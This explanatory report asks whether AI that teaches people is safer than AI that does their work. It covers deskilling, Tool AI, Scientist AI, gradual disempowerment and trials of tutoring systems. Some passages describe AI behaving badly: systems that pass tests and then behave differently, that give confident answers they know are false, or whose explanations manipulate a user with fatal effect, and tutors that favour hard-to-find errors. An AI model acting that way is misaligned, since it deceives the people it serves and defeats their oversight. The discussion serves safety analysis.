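# Is AI that teaches people safer than AI that does the work for them?

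## The two uses of AI and how they are compared

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can help a person with a task by doing it for them or by teaching them to do it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are used for both. The difference matters for safety because an AI system may be wrong, follow aims that its makers did not intend, or stop working, and the resulting harm depends on what the person still knows how to do.

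Suppose the office manager of a small company that rents out building machinery needs a contract clause that caps what the company owes a customer when a machine breaks down. The manager can describe the deal to a chatbot, read the clause it writes and paste it into the contract. This takes a few minutes, but the manager will need the chatbot again for the next unusual contract. Alternatively, the manager can spend some evenings using the chatbot to learn what such a cap does and to get criticism on practice clauses, then write the real clause without it. Nobody could tell from the signed contract alone which method the manager used.

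Suppose the chatbot has the law slightly wrong. In England a business cannot limit its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, and this chatbot always leaves that exception out. If the chatbot drafted the contracts, a lawyer can search them for the error. If it taught the manager how liability clauses work, the manager may go on writing the error into contracts for years after the company has dropped the chatbot. But a manager who understands what the clause is for is more likely to notice that something is missing. It is not obvious which use leaves the company worse off.

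A *substitute* is an AI that does a task, or the part that takes skill, in a person's place. A *tutor* is an AI that someone uses so that they can later do the task without it. *Unaided performance* is how well a person does the task without the AI. *Withdrawal* is the moment when the AI becomes unavailable because someone switches it off, it fails, or its supplier takes it away.

### From steroid to coach

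Most real use falls somewhere between these two. Hofman, Goldstein and Rothschild (2023), in *A Sports Analogy for Understanding Different Ways to Use AI*, describe the range by comparing AI to three aids in sport. At the bad end, AI works like a steroid, which improves performance now but leaves the athlete worse off later. Their example is a student who has to critique a passage of text, pastes it into ChatGPT and hands in the result. The student may never learn to write a critique, or may slowly lose the ability. In the middle, AI works like a running shoe, which makes a runner faster while it is worn and does no lasting harm. An analyst with survey answers in 20 languages can have a model translate and sort them, and still judge what the answers mean. At the good end, AI works like a coach. Someone studying for a certificate in a complex computer system might have a chatbot generate practice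 questions and give feedback, and would keep the skill afterwards.

The shoe is harder to classify. The analyst's AI clearly substitutes for a translator, and once it is withdrawn, the analyst cannot read the answers. But the analyst could never read them, and so has lost no skill. Whether a tool is a steroid or a shoe therefore depends on which skills its user needs, and that changes over time. Hofman and colleagues point out that people once prized long division but now let the skill fade because a calculator is nearly always within reach. They think it is fine for a banker to use one for compound interest, but a bad idea to give one to a child who is learning to add. They also warn businesses that "having only one way to solve a problem is a point of vulnerability", which applies when an AI tool is withdrawn.

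Small design choices can move a tool along the range between teaching and doing the work. A spell checker teaches a little each time if it marks a possible misspelling and shows the correct spelling, but teaches nothing if it corrects the word silently. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) make a related distinction between automation tools, such as dishwashers, and collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which are useless without the user's own expertise. They argue that AI can be either, though not both at once in the same task, depending on its design and how someone chooses to use it. Experts tend to test ideas on a chatbot, while novices often treat it as an oracle. Collaboration is not the same as teaching, since a doctor can work well with a stethoscope for decades and still be unable to hear a faint heart murmur without it.

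ChatGPT shows that a small change can turn an AI that does people's work into one that teaches them. OpenAI offers a "study mode" that asks questions and gives hints where the ordinary chatbot would answer, and it works with every ChatGPT model, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*. When study mode launched in July 2025, it differed from the ordinary chatbot only in a set of written instructions that the model received along with the user's messages, as OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* explained. In *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, Willison (2025) published an extract from these instructions with the central rule "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM".

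Students can leave ChatGPT's study mode with one press of the backspace key, unless a school has made it compulsory or a parent has scheduled it. OpenAI acknowledges that the chatbot sometimes gives direct answers even in this mode. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* describes an attempt to write an essay with it. The chatbot supplied a thesis sentence with blanks to fill in, and later a rewritten opening paragraph, offered as an "example", that a student could copy. A product's label is therefore weak evidence of how people use it, and anyone studying the effects of an AI tutor has to check that people used it as a tutor.

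### Four ways to fail

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts the dangers of AI partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. Three of its four categories apply directly to tutors and substitutes. The fourth, structural risk, covers harm that arises among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault. This report adds withdrawal to the list because the two uses differ so much in what they leave a person able to do.

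The simplest failure is *honest error*, in which the system produces something harmful without representing the harm internally. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line by overloading it, having no information that the line needs maintenance. The chatbot that leaves out the exception for death and injury could be making an honest error, perhaps because most of the contracts in its training data came from another country.

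A *misaligned* AI pursues something other than what its users or makers intend. It is *subtly* misaligned when ordinary use does not reveal this. Shah and colleagues use a narrower test, that the system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent, but they also count instinct-like biases left by training as knowing. One of their examples is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though it has information showing they are false. Ordinary testing is good at finding honest errors, because they occur whether or not anyone is looking, but a misaligned system might pass its tests and behave differently afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites laboratory demonstrations of this possibility.

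*Withdrawal* means losing access to the AI, which can happen even if everything it wrote was correct. The supplier might have an outage, the price might rise, a regulator might intervene, or the manager might be in a meeting where laptops aren't allowed.

*Misuse* means that the user sets out to do harm, against the developer's intent, and the AI helps. A more capable AI makes misuse worse. An AI substitute carries out one harmful task at a time, and its developer can cut off access, but an AI tutor may teach the user to do the task alone.

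These failures overlap, as Shah and colleagues say their own categories do, and the damage each one does depends a good deal on the user. Four more terms describe what happens on the user's side.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never learning the skill, as when a student never learns to write a critique, is a different problem and calls for a different study. *Automation complacency* means checking a machine less closely because it is usually right. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), summarising older research on human factors, treats it as a matter of attention, in which people attend less to whatever a machine is already handling.

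People show *automation bias* when they follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both forms and notes that their size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. *Bias inheritance* occurs when a person keeps repeating an AI's systematic error after the AI is gone. The manager who still omits the exception a year later has inherited a bias, and the chatbot may no longer be available to inspect.

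### What a score can show

Suppose the company wants to know whether the chatbot has made its manager better at contracts, and finds that the clauses from the past six months are excellent. The company can learn almost nothing about the manager's skill from them, because the chatbot might have produced the same clauses for anybody.

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) draws a distinction that is still useful. Effects *with* a technology are what people achieve while working with it, and effects *of* it are what stays with them when they work without it. Psychologists had long made a similar distinction for teaching in general. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning by long-term retention or transfer, and performance by what a teacher can measure during instruction. Performance is often a poor guide to learning, and can overstate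 or understate it. The paper describes early experiments with animals and on motor skills which showed that learning can take place with no visible change in performance.

Research on AI has often blurred the difference between performing well with AI and learning from it. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, criticise a pooled analysis of 69 studies for setting out to examine "student learning" but reporting academic performance. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) observes that much of the research on AI at work measures how people do while the AI is available. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) notes that when a tool can solve the whole exercise, a separate task may be needed to find out what the student learned. Yan and colleagues ask for retention tests, which come after a delay, and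 transfer tests, which pose a new kind of problem.

Even a good unaided test can miss bias inheritance. An examiner who marks the manager's clause for clarity and completeness might give it a high grade without checking the one exception that the chatbot got wrong. To find an inherited error, the examiner has to test for it specifically, so somebody must already suspect what the error is.

The design of the comparison matters as much as the test. In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to two or more groups and treat the groups alike except in the thing under study. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the thing under study is the likely cause. The British government's guidance *Randomised controlled trial* says that choosing the comparison group can be difficult, and much of the argument about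 tutors is over this choice. A trial that compares a tutor with no help at all cannot show whether the tutor beats a textbook, and neither comparison tests a substitute that does the work for people. Researchers sometimes have to assign whole schools or clinics instead of individuals, and these trials need to be larger.

A before-and-after study measures the same group before a change and again afterwards. It is cheaper and often the only option, since few hospitals would randomly choose which doctors go without practice for ten years. However, something else may have changed in the meantime. The companion guidance, *Before-and-after study*, gives the example of a depression app, some of whose users would have recovered without it. If a clinic's doctors do worse after they start using AI, the cause might be the AI, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. A second group that went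 through the same months without the change gives some idea of what would have happened anyway, though without random assignment the two groups may differ from the start.

Researchers usually report the size of an effect in *standard deviations* (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group, so that they can compare results from different tests:

effect = (average score with the AI tutor − average score without it) ÷ SD

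If scores on a drafting test have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points and trained people score 3 points higher on average than untrained people, the effect is 0.2 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

A common rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen treats 0.2 SD as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The Center for Global Development explains that Cohen based those figures mostly on social psychology experiments with American students. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) argues that effects that are small by Cohen's standard are large for programmes in real schools. According to the Center, Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 SD across nearly 750 randomized trials in education and proposed calling anything above 0.20 large. Kraft's benchmarks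 are for standardised tests of school achievement and do not apply to surgeons or pilots. An SD also does not measure harm, since a drop of 0.1 SD in drafting could come from untidy punctuation or from the missing exception.

### Which cases bear on which question

The argument that teaching is the safer use comes partly from an older debate about "tool AI", meaning AI that informs people and leaves them to act. Whether the argument is correct depends on several factual questions, and answering them all requires evidence from more than one field.

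The most basic question is whether a tutor raises unaided performance at all, and whether a substitute lowers it. Evidence on this comes from tutoring software in schools and navy training, and from an experiment with two chatbots in Turkish classrooms. Evidence from programmers and lawyers helps with cases between the two, where people might learn something while the AI does part of the job. Go and chess raise the further question of how much people can learn from a machine that plays far better than they do and cannot always explain its moves in terms they understand.

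Colonoscopy and aviation are good fields for studying deskilling and what happens when the machine is taken away, because doctors and pilots had the skill before they used the machine and may need it again at short notice. AI agents that work directly on live computer systems show how much damage AI that does the work for people can do before anyone steps in.

The remaining cases concern the lasting effects of bad teaching. Experiments with a biased assistant test whether people keep repeating its errors after it is removed. Research on chatbots that flatter, mislead or persuade examines how a tutor could distort people's beliefs while seeming to help them. In biology, where the worry is misuse, the question is whether AI can give novices dangerous skills they would otherwise lack.

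## Why teaching might be safer, and a way to count the damage

Teaching might be safer because the chatbot's errors have to pass through a person before they can do harm. If a chatbot drafts the machinery company's contracts and the manager pastes them in unread, every error in a draft reaches a customer. If the chatbot only teaches, the manager writes each clause and may forget what the chatbot got wrong, doubt it, or find a textbook that contradicts it, so some of the errors should never reach a customer.

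People who have learned a task can also carry on without the AI, which helps in an outage and makes it easier for the company to switch the AI off on purpose. A company that suspects its chatbot of giving bad legal advice can stop using it the same afternoon if the manager can draft contracts alone. If nobody there can, the company has a reason to keep using a chatbot it no longer trusts.

Skill also helps people check machines, and the company can get this benefit without giving up substitutes. It could use a tutor to train the manager and then let another AI write first drafts, as long as the manager gets enough practice to stay competent.

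All of this assumes that pupils filter out errors instead of absorbing them, that they stay in practice, and that the AI's work remains simple enough for a person to judge. Much of the debate over these assumptions predates chatbots that were good enough to teach.

### Tool AI and Scientist AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that a research group working on the dangers of advanced AI had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage, whose main example is Google Maps. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

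On this account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. A tool then summarises the result for its user, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can leave out the second. Karnofsky argued that even an AI with general abilities beyond a human's could work as a tool, and that it would have no reason to trick anyone because it would have no overarching goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) also questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent, and instead described it as a collection of services.

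A tool in this sense does not have to teach its user. A driver can follow Google Maps for years without learning the way, so the software replaces the driver's own route-finding even though the driver turns the wheel. Karnofsky's proposal leaves it to a person to act on the AI's advice, but it does not make that person able to tell good advice from bad.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues give the most developed recent version of the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. Its world model would generate theories that could explain a set of observations, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. If the manager asked whether a clause was valid, it would ideally give a probability, with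 reasons the manager could question further.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the range of things a system can do). They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one should prevent most cases of people losing control. Their design would have no goals and very few affordances. Each question has one correct probability, given the world model, and training pushes the output towards it, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. They acknowledge that real training would only approximate this ideal.

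They also acknowledge that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. As a defence, they suggest that another copy of the system estimate the chance of harm from each question or answer and block the risky ones. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for the design, by a team led by Bengio. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the method falls short in theory and practice, and that its supporters have not thought through what would happen if it worked.

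A good tutor decides which example to show, when to give a hint and what to leave for next week based on how each choice will affect the pupil. A Scientist AI, even if it works, only reports probabilities and makes no such decisions, so Bengio's safety argument supports an AI that people use like a reference book more than it supports one that teaches.

### When nobody needs the skill

Losing the ability to work without AI could also matter to a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their economies, governments and cultures without any AI seizing power. These systems serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes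 has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken, and most people would have less money to influence what the economy produces.

One step in this process, "anticipatory disinvestment", directly concerns teaching. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop building a skill because they think AI will soon take it over. Fewer people then have the skill, which makes handing the work to AI more necessary. The machinery company might decide not to train its next manager in contracts because it expects next year's chatbot to draft them all. A year later it would have to use the chatbot, even if the chatbot drafted contracts badly.

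AI tutors could slow this cycle by making skills easier to learn, but they probably could not stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to companies that do not. Skilled workers have little more influence than unskilled ones if no employer needs them. But the scenario assumes that AI keeps improving without interruption, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds the same assumption in several similar accounts.

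### The case against

The writer Gwern makes the same point about competition in more detail in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, better software can at most double the system's speed. Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because an AI that can choose which data to study or which experiment to run learns more from the same resources. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so it should do at least as well as a tool at any task.

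Others think tools will turn into agents. *Tools want to become agents* observes that an AI looking for the best plan may find that the plan uses the AI itself as an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on AI risk, gives the simpler reason that customers want agents, so AI companies are building them.

Karnofsky answered an early form of this objection by arguing that anyone who released a powerful agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that security measures should stop them. That answer looks weaker now that leading companies openly compete to build agents. But Gwern's argument is about which kind of AI people will choose, and it could be entirely right without agents being any safer. It also applies less well to tutors than to tools. Someone who wants a signed contract may well prefer an agent, but someone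 who wants to be able to draft contracts cannot get that skill from an agent that drafts them. People will use tutors for as long as they want the skills, so anticipatory disinvestment is the more serious threat to tutors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, raised a different objection in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), which is that teaching is itself a way of acting on the world. An AI that explains a plan needs some standard for choosing among a vast number of possible explanations. If the standard is how accurate the user's beliefs become, the AI has to predict how each explanation would change the user's mind. If the standard is how good the final result is, a false explanation might score highest because of what it leads the user to do. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and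 the AI replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient believes it and commits suicide, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.

This objection applies to a tutor even more than to Google Maps, because a tutor's purpose is to change what people believe and can do. A misaligned tutor could affect thousands of contracts through its pupils, and an observer would see only lessons. Pupils have some protection, because they can check the lessons against books and with colleagues, an inspector can read the transcripts, and a false rule may fail visibly when someone applies it. A beginner with no other teacher is the least protected. In a comment beneath Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky did not completely deny that tools might be safer than agents, but thought that a safe tool would not be much easier to design.

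The remaining objection is that people may not be able to check the AI's advice. Yudkowsky pointed out that a chess computer can recommend a move, but its full reason may be a search through billions of possible continuations. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

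Mathematics now has a more striking case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second, without sleeping, would need more than six months to finish. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

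People could certify the proof without being better at number theory than Claude. They needed a sound checking program, and they had to know that the statement it checked really was the Riemann hypothesis. So people can sometimes check work that they could not have done, which removes one reason for teaching them to do it. But this requires a standard of correctness that a computer can apply. No program can certify that a liability clause suits a particular deal, so the best available checker is still someone who understands contracts. If AI begins to write contracts that no lawyer can follow, using a tutor to train more lawyers will not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable to people, which would keep human checking possible but might mean giving up some of what AI could do.

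### How much skill an employer would keep

Practice costs money, so how much skill people have left when AI is withdrawn depends partly on what their employers were willing to pay for. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) opens with the example of Google, where AI now generates about three-quarters of new code and engineers approve it. When the AI fails, an engineer has to do the work unaided. The paper uses a mathematical model to work out how much of engineers' ability to do this a company would choose to maintain.

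In the model, a worker completes a share *s* of tasks correctly when working alone, and the AI completes a share *α* when it functions. The AI fails with probability *π*. The company chooses the worker's engagement, *e*, which runs from 0 (leave everything to the AI) to 1 (involve the worker fully, through hands-on work or close review). The expected share of tasks done correctly is:

output = (1 − *π*) × [*α* + *δe*(*s* − *α*)] + *πs*

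Here *δ* is the worker's influence on the result while the AI is running. For a worker who is less skilled than the AI, *s* − *α* is negative, so more engagement makes today's output worse. What the company gets in return is a more skilled worker later:

next period's skill = *s* + (1 − *π*) × [*e*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*] × (*α* − *s*)

The rate of erosion, *γ*, governs how quickly people lose skill when the AI does their work. The learning rate, *φ*, governs how much they gain by staying involved. Skill holds steady when the expression in square brackets equals zero, which happens at this level of engagement:

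*e* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

In one illustration, Singh and colleagues use *γ* = 0.3 and *φ* = 0.5. A worker whose AI fails 45% of the time then keeps the same skill at an engagement of 0.57. That figure rises to 0.86 if the AI fails 10% of the time and to 0.98 if it fails 1% of the time, because rarer failures give the worker less practice. As the AI improves, the company needs the worker's skill less often but has to do more to preserve it. Researchers on automation have discussed this problem since the 1980s.

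A company that looks only one period ahead leaves everything to the AI whenever the AI is better than the worker. A company that looks two periods ahead may set a target for how well its workers can do the job without the AI. It then spends the most on training its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and earn the lowest wages, and trains no one beyond the target. It lowers the target if it expects the AI to fail less often, but keeps it the same if it expects the AI to become more capable and fail just as often, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI is off.

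The results change when workers can move to another employer and take their skill with them. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, companies invest less in training, since a rival may get the benefit. In one example with two identical companies, one trains its workers, while the other trains nobody but earns slightly more per worker because it can draw on the skill its rival has built. If workers strongly prefer jobs that build skill, companies may use training to attract them. Companies then tend to train workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, and the least skilled may get no training.

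These results come from assumed formulas, not measurements of real workers. One assumption is that people who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, which studies of experienced doctors can test. The model also includes only the company's own revenue and wages. When a failure would hurt customers or bystanders who cannot make the company pay, the company has reason to keep less skill than they would want.

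### Counting the faulty work

A simple count with invented inputs can illustrate which facts determine whether a tutor or a substitute is safer. Suppose the chatbot that leaves out the exception for death and injury serves several hundred companies, which together sign 2,000 contracts a month that need the exception. This number is *R*, the number of faulty tasks per month if every affected task follows the AI.

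If the chatbot drafts the contracts, the damage is:

substitute = *R* × *S* + *D*

*S* is the number of months until someone fixes the fault, after which every new draft is correct. *D* is the number of errors people make later, when they have to work alone and are out of practice.

If the chatbot teaches people to draft the contracts, the damage is:

tutor = *a* × *R* × (*T* + *h* / ln 2)

Here *a* is the share of affected tasks in which learners copy the error, and *T* is the number of months until someone finds the fault. Some learners never hear about the fault and others slip back into the habit, so the number of faulty contracts per month is assumed to halve every *h* months after it is found. The total over this decline equals *h* / ln 2 further months at the full rate, or about 1.44 × *h*.

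The table uses *a* = 0.35 throughout, so the tutor's pupils produce 700 faulty contracts a month until someone finds the fault.

| Assumptions | Substitute | Tutor |
|---|---:|---:|
| *S* = 3, *D* = 0; *T* = 3, *h* = 1 | 6,000 | about 3,110 |
| *S* = 3, *D* = 0; *T* = 12, *h* = 6 | 6,000 | about 14,460 |
| *S* = 12, *D* = 0; *T* = 12, *h* = 6 | 24,000 | about 14,460 |
| *S* = 3, *D* = 9,000; *T* = 12, *h* = 6 | 15,000 | about 14,460 |

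If the companies find the tutor's fault in three months and the error fades quickly, the tutor does about half as much damage as the substitute. If they need a year and the error fades slowly, it does more than twice as much. If the error has a half-life of six months, the tutor does slightly more damage than the substitute even when someone finds the fault as soon as the pupils have learned the error, because about 6,060 errors still follow.

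The tutor does worse in the second row mostly because the search takes longer. This is plausible because the pupils' contracts would all be worded differently, and each omission would look like that person's own mistake. A substitute's drafts probably share the same wording, which makes them easy to search, and the supplier can correct the software in one place. But people may not find a substitute's errors quickly. If both faults last a year, as in the third row, the tutor is safer.

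A positive *D* counts against the substitute. In the second row, the tutor would be the better choice only if *D* exceeded about 8,460. Suppose the same companies together sign 20,000 contracts a month, then lose the chatbot, and their staff get an extra 5% of contracts wrong for nine months while they relearn the work. That gives 1,000 extra errors a month and a *D* of 9,000, as in the fourth row. If the supplier fixes the chatbot and nobody loses access to it, *D* stays at zero.

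Experiments with a biased assistant give some idea of *a*, and studies of doctors give some idea of how much skill people lose, but no one can yet estimate *D* for a whole society. Fan (2026) explains why in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Records of AI use cover millions of conversations but do not show what the users can do alone. Experiments that test unaided performance usually involve about a thousand people at most. Fan concludes that the evidence does not support a claim about the whole population in either direction.

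The count also leaves out ordinary human mistakes. People who have learned from a tutor may draft worse contracts than a substitute would, even when neither has the fault. If they got an extra 2% of the 20,000 monthly contracts wrong, those 400 errors a month would erase the tutor's lead in the first row in just over seven months.

It also doesn't measure severity. Most contracts without the exception will never matter, because nobody gets hurt, but one might matter a great deal. And it treats errors as separate events, although people who learned from the same AI share its mistakes. If one AI tutor has trained most of a profession, the colleagues who review a contract may all have the same knowledge gap as the person who wrote it. The fault could then take much longer to find than any single company would expect.

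Finally, the formulas only cover accidental faults. A misaligned AI might favour errors that are hard to find, or act only when the damage would be greatest. A substitute with access to live systems could do more harm in an hour than the missing exception does in a year. A tutor might correctly teach a dangerous skill to someone who intends to misuse it, and the count of faulty tasks would still be zero.

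## Tutoring software in schools and in navy training

Schools and armed forces used tutoring software for decades before chatbots could teach. Researchers usually judge the software by tests that learners take without it, so there is a good deal of evidence on whether it improves unaided performance. Most of this evidence concerns *intelligent tutoring systems*, programs that follow a learner through each step of a problem.

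### How an intelligent tutoring system works

Suppose a pupil has to solve 3x + 5 = 20. A simple exercise program marks only the final answer right or wrong. An intelligent tutoring system has the pupil enter each line of working. Its designers have split algebra into small skills, such as removing a constant from one side or dividing by the number in front of x, and have written rules for each skill and for common mistakes. If the pupil enters 3x = 25, the program can detect that the pupil added 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, and can comment on that mistake.

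A pupil who is stuck can ask for a hint. The first hint is usually general, perhaps a question about how to get 3x on its own. Later hints are more specific, and the last one often tells the pupil the step. The hints keep pupils from staying stuck, but also let them finish a problem without thinking about it.

The program also estimates which skills the pupil has. A common method is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Corbett and Anderson described in 1995. For each skill, the program stores the probability that the pupil knows it and revises this after every attempt. Suppose the program starts at 40% for removing a constant. It assumes that a pupil who knows the skill slips 10% of the time, and that a pupil who doesn't know it guesses right 20% of the time. If the pupil gets the step right, the new probability is:

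P(knows it, given a right answer) = (0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75

The pupil may also have learned the skill from this attempt. If the program puts the chance of that at 15%, the estimate rises a little more:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to about 0.22. A second right answer would raise it to just over 0.95, a common threshold for *mastery*. The program sets more problems on the same skill until the pupil reaches the threshold, then moves on.

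This estimate can be wrong. The program cannot distinguish a pupil who copied both answers from a neighbour from one who understood them. Designers usually count a step as wrong if the pupil asked for a hint first, so pupils don't get credit for answers they took from hints. The basic method also assumes that pupils never forget, so a pupil rated as having mastered a skill on Monday can fail the same problem a month later.

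### Results before chatbots

VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, argued that following a pupil's thinking more closely improves tutoring only up to the point where the tutor responds to each step. Many researchers had assumed that the benefit kept growing, so that human tutors would do best, followed by intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) and then by programs that mark only answers. In VanLehn's review of earlier experiments, human tutors raised scores by 0.79 SD compared with no tutoring, programs that responded to each step by 0.76 SD, and programs that marked only answers by 0.31 SD. Programs that also questioned pupils about the reasoning behind a step did no better than those that checked the step itself.

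*StudentBench* (2026) repeated the comparison using language models. It randomly assigned students, most of them aged 18 to 23, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and tested them on material from the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. An experiment like this shows what a tutoring session can do, but a school also has to get its pupils to take part.

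The measured benefit of tutoring software depends heavily on the test. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, pooled 50 controlled evaluations and found a median gain of 0.66 SD over conventional teaching. The average gain was 0.73 SD on local tests, written by teachers or researchers, but only 0.13 SD on standardized tests. Local tests tend to follow the software's lessons closely, so they favour pupils who have practised the same problems. Standardized tests may miss real learning because they cover a whole course, including much that the software never taught.

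The more relevant figure depends on what people will have to do alone. The local test is a fair guide if the manager of the machinery company needs to write only one kind of clause. If the manager will have to deal with unfamiliar contracts during an outage, the result will probably be closer to the smaller figure.

The best-known trial in ordinary schools tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course that combines an intelligent tutoring system with a textbook and lessons from a teacher. In *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale*, Pane, Griffin and colleagues (2014) matched similar schools among 147 in seven American states and randomly chose which would adopt the course. The schools got about as much support as ordinary customers. The course had no detectable benefit in the first year, but in the second it raised high-school scores by about 0.2 SD. The estimate for middle schools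 was similar but not statistically significant. Teachers may have needed a year to learn how to run the course, in which case a school that judged it after one year would have dropped it too early.

Far larger gains came from the US Navy's Digital Tutor, which trained new sailors to maintain computer networks. With funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the developers studied expert human tutors working one to one with sailors, then built software that imitated their methods. Fletcher and Morrison (2012), in *DARPA Digital Tutor: Assessment Data*, compared sailors who had spent 16 weeks on this course with graduates of a conventional 35-week course and with technicians who averaged more than nine years' experience. Small teams from each group had to find and repair network faults without the tutor. The Digital Tutor's graduates solved 74% of the problems they attempted, compared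 with 52% for the experienced technicians and 38% for the conventional graduates.

This is the clearest example of a tutor preparing people to do a difficult job without its help. But the groups were small, and the comparison with sailors who had nine years of experience could not be randomized. The Digital Tutor also covered only one trade and took up most of the sailors' working day for four months. Few schools or employers could offer similar training.

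### Three trials from 2026

Unlike older tutoring systems, chatbots can discuss almost any question in a pupil's own words. Three large trials reported in 2026 tested chatbots in ordinary courses, with very different results.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks questions. For eight weeks, students in these classes used it in two of their four weekly lessons, working in pairs and sharing a device. The teacher set the goal, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers of the other classes had received the same training but taught their usual lessons.

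An outside company wrote and marked the tests. Classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations (SD) higher at the end than classes without it, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. Grade 8 classes with Gemini scored about 0.35 SD higher than those without it, but grade 7 classes with Gemini scored 0.08 SD lower.

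Google and Fab AI attribute the results to the whole arrangement, including the teachers' planning and the work in pairs, and call the teachers' part as essential as Gemini's. The trial cannot separate the effects of these parts, because the comparison classes had neither Gemini nor the new kind of lesson. Google also has a stake in the results because it makes Gemini, but the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and the testing company calculated the scores without knowing which students had used Gemini.

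The Tennessee trial ran for two school years and found much smaller gains. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor on the exercise website Khan Academy that gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. In each of 18 middle schools, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already had a remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes on most days. Pupils in the other grades continued with their usual remedial work, which often included exercise software without an AI tutor.

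Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year, rising to 0.08 SD in the second year. These averages include pupils who had caught up and left the remedial sessions. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of participation in the second year added 0.14 SD. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, treats this as the main result in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The estimate assumes that pupils who left the sessions got no lasting benefit from them. If they did benefit, the true figure is lower.

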